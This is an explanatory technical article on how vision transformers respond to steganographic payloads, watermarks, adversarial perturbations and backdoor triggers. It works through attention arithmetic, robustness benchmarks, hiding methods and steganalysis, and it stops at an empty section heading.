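# Robustness of vision transformers to steganographic and other hidden image perturbations

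## How a vision transformer reads an image, and how robustness is measured

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes those lists according to how well they match. The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, a type of network built for text, to images with as few changes as possible.

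An image can contain changes that people do not notice, such as a hidden message or watermark, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output, compression, or noise computed to make a model fail. Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct despite such changes. Most published measurements use the computed noise, called an adversarial perturbation, and few use hidden messages. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states that vision transformers remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, much as older image networks do.

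### From pixels to tokens

ViT-B/16 is the usual reference model. B stands for Base, the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 values. The model cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of patches that do not overlap. Each of the 196 patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values.

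A learned matrix multiplies the 768 values of a patch to produce the patch's token, a vector that also has 768 values. The lengths match by coincidence; ViT-Large turns the same 768 values into 1,024. Because this step is linear, a change to the pixels shifts the token by an amount that depends only on the change and the matrix, not on the original image.

The tokens don't yet include the positions of their patches, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. It also puts an extra token at the front, the CLS token (short for "classification"), bringing the total to 197 tokens. The CLS token starts out identical for every image, and the classifier at the end uses only this token. All its information about the image comes through attention, so a hidden change can alter the classification only through attention.

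Twelve layers follow, each with two blocks. If z stands for the tokens entering a layer, the layer computes:

z′ = Attention(Norm(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(Norm(z′)) + z′

Norm evens out the scale of the numbers in each token. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It widens the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result back to 768. The added z and z′ are residual connections. Each block adds its result to its input, so the original embedding, with any trace of a hidden change in it, remains a term in the sum through every block.

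After the twelfth layer, a linear classifier turns the CLS token into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Most of the results below use ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model has 86 million learned parameters.

### Attention, worked through with three tokens

Inside the attention block, three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V. The block then computes:

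softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by its row's total, which gives each row positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

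Suppose there are three tokens, d is 4, and the query of token 1 is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | First entry of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 10 |

The first entry of token 1's output is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 5 + 0.090 × 10, or about 2.79. If a hidden change in patch 3 turns its key into (1, 1, 0, 1) but leaves its value the same, its score rises from 0 to 1. The weights become 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the entry rises to 3.76. That is an increase of about a third, although patch 1 has not changed.

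Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) point out in *QUEST* that the lengths of these vectors matter separately from their directions. A longer query sharpens the distribution. Doubling the query in the original example gives weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A longer key raises the token's weight for every query that points in roughly the same direction as the key. Doubling the key of token 2 instead gives tokens 1 and 2 equal weights of 0.468. Trained models can put most of the weight on a few tokens. In one photograph of several macaws, a standard ViT relied on a few of the birds and misclassified the image when noise covered the region containing them.

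ViT-B/16 runs twelve such computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. Each head has its own matrices and a d of 64. The model joins their outputs into 768 numbers and multiplies them by one more matrix.

A convolutional neural network (CNN), the older standard for images, builds its features from small neighbourhoods by sliding the same filters over the whole picture. When an object moves, its features move with it, and information from distant regions is combined only after several layers. A ViT has almost none of this structure built in and has to learn how patches relate in space. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image while others stayed local, and that the average attention distance grew with depth. ViTs need a lot of data to learn these spatial relations. Those trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage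 points below comparable CNNs, but they matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. A hidden change can spread faster through a ViT than through a CNN, because an altered patch in one corner can affect every token after a single layer.

### The size of a change, and its fineness

The perturbation δ is the changed image minus the original, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Its L-infinity size is the largest absolute value among its entries, and its L2 size is the square root of the sum of their squares. A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is an upper limit on one of these sizes.

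The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same perturbations differently. Changing every colour value of the photograph by 4/255, or four steps in an ordinary 8-bit image file, gives an L-infinity size of 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives a size of exactly 1 in both norms. A perturbation budget is therefore hard to interpret without its norm, and sometimes without knowing whether it applies to each patch or the whole image. Zhang and colleagues, who analyse a simplified two-layer ViT, set the budget for each patch separately. If a perturbation used the full per-patch L2 budget in all 196 patches of ViT-B/16, its L2 size over the whole image would be 14 times that budget.

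Work on hidden messages more often reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change per colour value, counted in 8-bit steps. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. One step everywhere gives 48.1 dB and four steps everywhere give 36.1 dB. For a given image size, PSNR is the L2 size on another scale, and because it is based on an average, it can hide a large change to a few values. The single switched colour value above has a PSNR of 51.8 dB, higher than one step everywhere, though it might show up as a dot on a plain background. PSNR also doesn't measure the direction of a change, meaning which values go up and which go down together.

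Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. The slow fade of a sky has low frequency, and a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency the pixel grid allows. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) separates these frequencies by rewriting an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, applied the DCT to the perturbation δ alone, kept either a 32 by 32 block of the coarsest coefficients or a 192 by 192 block of the finest, transformed the result back and added it to the clean image. This lets researchers test a model on the coarse or the fine part of the same attack.

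### Attacks as measuring instruments

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

robust accuracy = share of images x for which f(x + δ) = y for all δ of size ε or less

Here f is the model and y is the true class. Robust accuracy measures the worst case over every δ within the budget. A hidden message that was not optimized against the model adds only one such δ to each image, so if it fits the budget, accuracy on images carrying it cannot be lower than the true robust accuracy and may be far higher.

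Testers can't try every δ, because at 4/255 each of the 150,528 colour values can take up to nine levels. Instead they run an attack, a procedure that searches for a δ that causes an error. Finding one proves that the image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value unless a mathematical proof backs it, and the weaker the search, the looser the bound.

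The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest search. Training computes how the loss, a measure of error, responds to each weight. FGSM holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each colour value, then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

This works well if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the budget. Where it curves, one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips every colour value back to within ε of the original:

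xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

It often starts from a random point inside the budget. Shao and colleagues used 40 steps; 10 and 100 are also common.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces these failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD can't use it to choose a step. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which doesn't change the predicted class of any image.

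Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so if one attack breaks half the images and another breaks the other half, robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero under both.

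The figures below come from Govindarajan and colleagues and from Shao and colleagues. They are the percentages of ImageNet images that models with no special defence classified correctly. Swin-S is a ViT variant that confines attention to local windows, and ResNet18 is a small CNN.

| Model | L-infinity budget | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 1/255 | 72.5 | 54.2 | 43.7 | 26.6 | Govindarajan and colleagues |
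| ViT-S/16 | 1/255 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 54.5 | 38.2 | Govindarajan and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.001 | 75.7 | – | 48.9 | 39.8 | Shao and colleagues |
| Swin-S | 0.001 | 81.8 | – | 40.0 | 7.9 | Shao and colleagues |
| ResNet18 | 0.001 | 70.0 | – | 24.9 | 14.3 | Shao and colleagues |

Each row uses the same model and perturbation budget, so the drop in accuracy from FGSM or PGD to AutoAttack comes entirely from a better search for harmful perturbations. Changing the attack can also reverse a ranking. Swin-S looks far more robust than ResNet18 under PGD but is clearly less robust under AutoAttack, and the gap is too large to be explained by the sample of 1,000 test images.

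Measured robustness depends just as much on the perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B/16's accuracy falls from 39.8% at a budget of 0.001 to 5.4% at 0.003 and zero at 0.01. The smallest of these budgets is only about a quarter of one 8-bit step, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round the perturbation away. The result at that budget is therefore better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of what an attacker could achieve with a saved image.

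The two groups of rows should not be compared. The ViT-S/16 that Shao and colleagues tested kept only 6.0% under AutoAttack at 0.003, while Govindarajan and colleagues report 38.2% for theirs at the nominally larger budget of 1/255. Different training might explain part of the gap. The budgets may also be on different scales. Image pipelines commonly divide colour values by their typical spread, roughly 0.225, before the model receives them, and a budget of 1/255 applied after that division equals about 0.0009 before it.

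### Why weak tests overstate a defence

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, nearly all of which their designers had presented as robust. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the full set of AutoAttack attacks. The models predate the ViT, but the overestimates came from the way they were tested.

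The k-winners-take-all defence shows how this happens. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny input changes make the network's internal values jump and the gradient becomes useless for guiding an attack. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-based attack FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, which showed that the defence had mostly made vulnerable images harder to find.

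Even a strong standard attack can fail to find adversarial images if it ignores the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. Suppose a defence compresses every image before classification. Compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD makes no progress. An adaptive attacker applies the real compression in the forward pass but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise.

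In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already undergone some adaptive testing, but the team got around every one, usually with a simpler attack than the designers had tried. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

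Headline results still come from attacks that are not designed to counter the defence. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports such results for a defence tested on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The method makes 31 altered copies of each input by cropping, blurring, compressing and adding noise. It then measures how the internal vector shifts from the original to each copy. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, it moves the original's vector further that way. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, accuracy was 94.8% on clean images and 99.4% on attacked ones.

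The attacked images were unexpectedly easier to classify than clean ones because the attack used the true label to compute its noise. The noise therefore contained information about that label, and reversing it could correct mistakes that CLIP makes on clean images. When Liu and colleagues computed the noise from CLIP's own predictions instead, accuracy under attack was 94.1%, about the same as plain CLIP on clean images. Both the 99.4% and the 94.1% apply only to an attacker who knows CLIP but does not know the defence is there. Liu and colleagues chose this setup because CLIP's weights are public, while they argue that operators usually keep such defences private.

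## What counts as a hidden perturbation

A hidden perturbation is any change to an image that people do not notice, whatever its purpose. Five kinds come up in work on vision models. Each is a perturbation δ as defined above, and it reaches a ViT as slightly different colour values. The kinds differ in why they exist, in whether somebody computed them against the model that will classify the image, and in how they affect image statistics, such as how often each colour value occurs and how closely neighbouring pixels agree.

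| Kind | Purpose | Computed against the classifier? | Usual effect on image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic payload | Carry a message whose existence stays secret | No | Slight, because the sender tries to preserve them |
| Invisible watermark | Identify an image's owner or origin | No | Often stronger, with redundancy to survive editing |
| Adversarial perturbation | Make a model go wrong | Yes | Often a shift in nearly every colour value |
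| Backdoor trigger | Produce a chosen output | Not necessarily; poisoned training fits the model to the trigger | A regularity that recurs across images |
| Processing trace | None; a by-product of compression or the camera | No | Lost fine detail, block edges, regular links between neighbouring pixels |

Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. The original picture is the cover image, the hidden data is the payload, and the picture that carries it is the stego image. A watermark also carries data, but its existence need not be secret. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (Wang, Byrnes and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between capacity, imperceptibility and robustness. Robustness here means that the hidden data survives editing. Watermark designers prioritise this and add redundancy to achieve it, while steganographers put secrecy first, so their payloads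 may not survive saving the file in another format.

An adversarial perturbation need not carry a message. The PGD search described above moves each colour value in whichever direction raises the model's loss, whereas message bits are unrelated to the loss. With a backdoor trigger, the attacker instead chooses a pattern first, then poisons the training data so that the model learns to respond to it. Processing traces are unintentional. JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, and most cameras measure only one of the three colours at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular pattern of correlations.

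### Writing bits into pixel values

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value, from 0 to 255, as eight binary digits. Flipping the last digit, the least significant bit (LSB), changes the value by 1, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111).

In LSB replacement, the sender converts the message to bits, usually encrypting it first so that the bits look random. A pseudorandom generator seeded with a shared secret key picks the pixels, and the sender overwrites the last bit of each chosen value with the next message bit. Hiding a 1 in the value 142 changes it to 143, and hiding a 0 leaves it unchanged. The receiver uses the same generator and key to find the pixels in order and read their last bits.

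Shukri, Qutub and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Vision Models Against Steganographic Perturbations*, wrote pseudorandom bits into 25% of the pixels. About half of such bits match the digit already there. If every colour value of a chosen pixel takes a bit, about 12.5% of all values change, each by one step. The mean squared error is therefore 0.125 × 1² = 0.125, and

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 0.125) ≈ 57.2 dB

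An adversarial perturbation that changes every value by four steps, the 36.1 dB case from the previous section, has a mean squared error of 16. That is 128 times the mean squared error of the LSB payload, although the largest change to any one value is only four times as big.

Payloads also vary widely in energy. Shukri and colleagues kept all their embedding methods above a PSNR of 40 dB, a common threshold for invisibility. That threshold corresponds to a mean squared error of 6.5, so a payload could meet it with 52 times the energy of the LSB example.

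LSB replacement leaves a statistical trace that no viewer would see. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* that it never lowers an even value and never raises an odd one. A 142 can become 143 but not 141, so values change only within fixed pairs, and random message bits bring the counts of the two values in each pair closer together. Suppose an image has 6,000 values of 142 and 4,000 of 143. Embedding in a quarter of them leaves about 5,750 and 4,250. If the original counts came from independent draws with a 60% chance of 142, their standard deviation would be 49, so the shift of 250 is about five times that. Luo and colleagues report detectors that catch LSB replacement when it has altered only five in every 10,000 pixels.

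LSB matching removes the asymmetry by randomly adding or subtracting one whenever the last digit needs to change. The PSNR stays the same, but the method still scatters noise over skies and blank walls, where neighbouring pixels normally have similar values. Later methods assign each pixel a penalty, high in smooth or regular areas and low in tangled texture. They then use a code to find the changes with the lowest total penalty that still let the receiver read the message, without needing to know the penalties. In an example from Luo and colleagues, one such method, S-UNIWARD, embedded 0.4 bits per pixel while changing 7.65% of the pixels, with a PSNR of 59.26 dB. That is about five message bits per changed pixel, compared with two for plain LSB replacement.

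### Changing frequency coefficients

The DCT, which the previous section used to split a perturbation into coarse and fine parts, is also where JPEG compression does its work. JPEG cuts each colour component into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, one for every wave pattern. It divides each coefficient F by an entry Q from a table and rounds:

k = round(F / Q)

The file stores the integers k, and a sender can hide a bit in the last binary digit of k, much as LSB replacement does with a colour value. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies k by Q and turns the waves back into pixels, so changing k by one adds a faint wave across the whole block. With Q = 10, most of the 64 pixels change a little, but none changes by more than 2.5 steps before the final rounding. The squared changes add up to 100, an average of 1.56 per pixel in the block.

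Changing k also adds the payload after JPEG's rounding. A message in the least significant bits of the pixels is added before the rounding, and compression tends to erase it because a change of one in a pixel value is usually much smaller than the rounding step.

Choosing which coefficients to alter is a compromise, because changes to coarse waves are easier to see and compression discards many of the fine waves. Shukri and colleagues used middle frequencies at 0.1 bits per pixel, or 6.4 bits per block. DCT embedding can still be visible. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) found faint block artefacts near edges and text in DCT images, while LSB images looked identical to the originals.

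A sender can also spread one bit over many coefficients. *On the Origin of Synthetic Information by Means of Steganographic Inheritance* (2026) describes two methods in which the sender projects a set of brightness coefficients onto a vector to get a single number. The sender shifts that number to encode the bit, then distributes the difference back over the coefficients along the same vector. The receiver repeats the projection to read the bit. Damage to one coefficient changes the number only slightly, which suits a watermark.

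These choices give the perturbations different frequency spectra. Random LSB changes spread their energy almost evenly over all spatial frequencies, much like white noise, while a DCT payload puts its energy in the frequencies the sender chooses.

### Hiding with a trained network

Learned hiding replaces the hand-written rule with two neural networks, an encoder E and a decoder D. Wang and colleagues write the process as E(C, M) = C′ and D(C′) = M′. The encoder takes the cover C and the message M and produces the stego image C′, and the decoder recovers M′, an estimate of the message, from C′. Training adjusts both networks together to keep C′ close to C and M′ close to M.

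*StegFormer* (Ke, Wu and Guo, 2024) hides a secret photograph inside a cover photograph of the same size. Its encoder receives the two pictures stacked as six colour channels. It passes them through transformer layers that first lower the resolution and then raise it, and outputs an ordinary three-channel picture, the stego image. The training procedure clips this image to the range from 0 to 255 before the decoder reconstructs the secret photograph from it. The loss has three terms, which penalise differences between the cover and the stego image, differences between the secret and its reconstruction, and values outside the permitted range.

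The range penalty addresses a weakness of earlier systems. According to Ke and colleagues, learned models tend to concentrate the secret in the high-frequency parts of the cover, which pushes some colour values outside the valid range, to levels such as 277 or −2. The decoder could read these values in the laboratory, but saving the image to a real file clips them to 255 and 0, and part of the secret is lost.

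Designers who want the data to survive editing simulate blur, cropping or compression between the encoder and decoder during training. Some add a discriminator, a network trained to tell stego images from covers, and train the encoder against it until the discriminator is right only half the time. The amount of hidden data depends on the intended use. A full-colour secret image the same size as the cover amounts to 24 bits per pixel, or about 1.2 million bits in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, though the decoder recovers it only approximately. Ke and colleagues put StegaStamp, a learned system built to survive distortion, at roughly 0.00125 bits per pixel, which would be about 63 bits in the same photograph.

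### Invisible is not undetectable

PSNR compares a stego image with its cover. In steganalysis, the search for hidden messages, the analyst normally doesn't have the cover and has to judge whether the image looks statistically like one with no hidden message.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned this into a definition of security. Alice and Bob are in prison, and a warden reads everything Alice sends. The warden knows how the hiding system works but not the secret key, and must decide whether a message came from P_C, the probability distribution of innocent covers, or from P_S, the distribution of stego messages. Cachin measures the gap between them by relative entropy:

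D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

The sum runs over all possible messages x. D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A system is ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero, in which case the warden can do no better than guess. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget. If the warden never accuses an innocent sender, the share of stego messages that go undetected is at least 2 to the power −ε. With ε = 0.1, the warden must miss at least 93% of them. With ε = 10, this minimum falls to 0.1%.

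The pair of values 142 and 143 shows how such a gap builds up. Embedding changed the proportions within the pair from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.575 and 0.425, a relative entropy of only 0.0019 bits. Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so 10,000 such values would contribute about 19 bits. Real pixels are not independent, and no warden knows the exact distribution of photographs, but a change far too small to see in any one place can still be plain across many pixels.

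Conversely, large changes can be perfectly secure. If covers consisted of purely random bits, Alice could combine her message with a random key of the same length, and the result would also be purely random. The warden would learn nothing, even though about half the bits would differ from the original cover. Cachin also imagines Alice sending a random image from a set that nobody can tell apart by eye, whether or not she has a message to hide. Invisibility helps there only because she also chooses at random when she has nothing to hide, whereas people sharing real photographs don't pick at random among near-copies.

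Nobody can write down P_C for real photographs, so researchers train detectors on examples and test them. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve hiding methods against eight detectors. The figures below are for ALASKA#2, a varied collection of photographs. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed stego images and false alarms. On these balanced test sets, a detector that flagged every image would score 0.67.

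| Hiding method | Payload | PSNR (dB) | F1, SRNet detector | F1, SiaStegNet detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIH | Image | 44.1 | 0.447 | 0.999 |
| StegFormer | Image | 42.0 | 0.459 | 0.996 |
| CLPSTNet | Text | 41.6 | 0.456 | 0.981 |
| SteganoGAN | Text | 40.2 | 0.525 | 0.883 |
| FNNS | Text | 35.6 | 0.894 | 0.983 |

Of the five methods, DeepMIH changes the image least, yet SiaStegNet detects it almost every time. SteganoGAN changes the image more but is the hardest for SiaStegNet to detect. Detectability therefore can't be inferred from PSNR, although the payloads differ too much for a clean comparison of the methods.

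The SRNet column shows how the opposite mistake could happen, since someone who had tested DeepMIH only against SRNet might have called it undetectable. *BAFLE-DCT*, which describes a method that alters middle frequencies in visually unimportant regions, reports detection rates of about 50% for SRNet and YeNet, no better than guessing. This is evidence that the method evades those two detectors as trained, but Cachin's condition is much stronger because it covers every possible test. Sun and colleagues also found that the performance of the benchmark's detectors dropped sharply on hiding methods and photo collections they had not trained on.

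Hiding an image does not guarantee that its content stays secret. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) reports that independently trained decoders can reveal the content of images hidden by learned models they have never encountered, with success varying by architecture. The analysis suggests that separately trained hiding networks converge on similar embedding patterns, though the exact mechanism is unknown.

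A payload that SiaStegNet easily detects can leave a ViT's prediction unchanged. Steganalysis networks often begin with filters that suppress the image's content and amplify the faint residue, whereas a classifier is trained to identify the content.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Papers sometimes call an adversarial perturbation a "watermark". *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (Sadik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) studies a ViT that classifies photographs of five skin conditions. The paper's "adversarial watermark" reduced the ViT's accuracy from 94.4% to 27.6%. The perturbation is computed with the PGD update and has no message, owner's identity or decoder. It is adversarial in both purpose and construction, so the drop in accuracy gives no reason to think that a hospital's ownership marks would confuse a diagnostic model.

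Fixed-network steganography is harder to classify, because it hides a real payload using the methods of an adversarial attack. The decoder is an untrained network whose random weights the sender and receiver can each generate from a shared key. The sender keeps these weights fixed and adjusts the perturbation by gradient steps until the decoder outputs the secret.

*RFNNS* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds several refinements. An image generator produces the cover from a shared key and prompt, so the receiver can recreate it exactly. The sender divides the cover into 8 by 8 blocks and changes only those whose texture variation is above a threshold. The search for the perturbation takes 1,500 steps. In the last 100, gradients from two steganalysis networks, SRNet and SiaStegNet, help make the image look as if it contains no hidden data. The receiver subtracts the recreated cover from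 the stego image and feeds the difference to the decoder.

Stego images made this way had a PSNR of 41 to 43 dB. StegExpose, an older statistical tool, detected them no better than chance. SiaStegNet reached 92.95% accuracy at the lower of two payload sizes after training on only 100 pairs of cover and stego images, even though a version of the same network had been used to help shape the perturbation.

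Whether a perturbation was "computed against the model" depends on which model is meant. Cheng and colleagues computed theirs against a random decoder and two steganalysis networks. For the steganalysis networks, it is fully an adversarial perturbation. For a ViT that classifies photographs, it is a payload, because the search never used the ViT's loss. This distinction disappears when the decoder is a classifier. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2021 scheme by Ghamizi and colleagues that encodes the secret by attacking several labels at once, so the misclassification is the message. Other perturbations hide a whole image and fool a classifier at the same time.

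Backdoor triggers also overlap with payloads. Shukri and colleagues mention attacks in which a hiding network generates invisible triggers that vary from image to image. The same stego image would be only a payload for a cleanly trained model but a trigger for a model that had learned to respond to it, so the pixels alone do not determine which kind of perturbation it contains.

Some methods leave no perturbation to classify. CRoSS, one of the systems Sun and colleagues tested, uses a diffusion model to generate a stego image from the secret and a description instead of editing an existing photograph. When they compared its output with a fixed cover, the PSNR was only 19.9 dB, a typical difference of about 26 steps per colour value. A person who sees only the finished picture has no original to compare it with and may notice nothing odd. Without a cover, δ is undefined, and neither a perturbation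 budget nor PSNR can describe how much the method changed.

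## How a small change moves the model's internal representations

A hidden perturbation enters a ViT through the patch embedding, the linear step that turns each patch into a token. If w holds the 768 weights used to compute one number in the token and δ is the change to the patch, that number shifts by w·δ. A tiny δ whose signs match those of the weights can therefore cause a much larger shift than a bigger δ whose contributions nearly cancel.

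### Direction against size

Suppose each colour value moves up or down by ε. The shift is largest when every value moves in the direction of its weight's sign, because then all the terms add up:

largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of the absolute weights is the L1 norm of w. If coin tosses choose the signs instead, most of the terms cancel. The average shift is then zero, and the typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, is

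typical shift = ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂

With n weights of equal size, the largest shift is √n times the typical one, or about 28 times for the 768 weights on a patch. If each weight has a size of 0.02 and ε is 4/255, the aligned change shifts the number by 0.24 and the random one shifts it by about 0.009. For an output that weighted all 150,528 colour values of the photograph equally, the ratio would be about 388. Equal weights give the largest ratio. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio for a patch is about 22, and if one weight is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1.

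The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which describes the effect as a sort of "accidental steganography" in which a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger. A control experiment in the paper showed that random noise rarely contains the aligned direction. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and the same kind of network still misclassified 86.2% of them after training on digits with random noise of plus or minus ε at every pixel.

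The LSB payload described above changes about an eighth of the colour values by one step each, in directions unrelated to the model's weights. By the same arithmetic, its typical effect on a token is about 0.35 times that of random one-step noise. If the weights were all equal in size, an aligned change of one step everywhere would shift a token entry about 78 times as far as the payload does. These are rough calculations for the first layer, not measurements on real payloads.

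Changing an image patch in certain directions has no effect on the model's representations. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 colour values, but ViT-B/32 turns them into only 768 numbers, which means that many different patches produce the same token. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, counted the independent directions that the patch embedding discards in several trained models. ViT-B/32 discards 2,304, ViT-S/16 discards 384, and ViT-B/16 discards only 2. Adding plainly visible noise along these directions did not change the predictions. Noise spread evenly over all directions would lose three quarters of its energy on entering ViT-B/32 and almost none on entering ViT-B/16. The team also used gradient descent to find noise that barely affects the output when added to the tokens, so the later layers also barely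 respond to some directions.

The linear description is exact only for the patch embedding. The normalisation, softmax and MLP that follow are nonlinear, which helps explain why PGD's many small steps lowered accuracy more than FGSM's single step in the tests described earlier.

Theory and experiments on other networks suggest the same limit. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that if a decision boundary in d dimensions is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case change to cross it. An attacker who can search only a random set of m directions needs a change √(d/m) times the worst-case size, or 14 times for 768 directions in the full photograph. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the response is less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. It studied networks whose response consists of linear pieces,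 and straight lines from images to their FGSM versions crossed more of these pieces than lines in random directions did. The factors of 28 and 388 explain why direction matters so much, but they do not predict how strongly a whole ViT will respond.

### Measuring the shift

Let h be a model's internal vector for an image and h′ its vector for the perturbed copy. Cosine similarity, h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖), compares only their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The L2 distance, ‖h − h′‖, also reflects differences in length. One shift can therefore be larger than another by L2 distance but smaller by cosine similarity. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 and a distance of 5, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96 and a distance of about 1.4. Each block of a ViT begins by normalizing the scale of its tokens, so a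 change in length alone usually matters less than a change in direction.

Cosine similarity can also make different images look alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but nearly all of it comes from the 10 they share. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues found a shared component like this in several widely used image models and subtracted the average vector before comparing.

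Neither measure shows whether a shift is large for a given model. To judge that, researchers divide the shift by the typical distance between unrelated images. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) is an early example of such scaling. In that study, many adversarial images were farther from their original class than ordinary images of that class are from one another, and most were unusually close to the class the attacker had chosen.

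### From layer to layer

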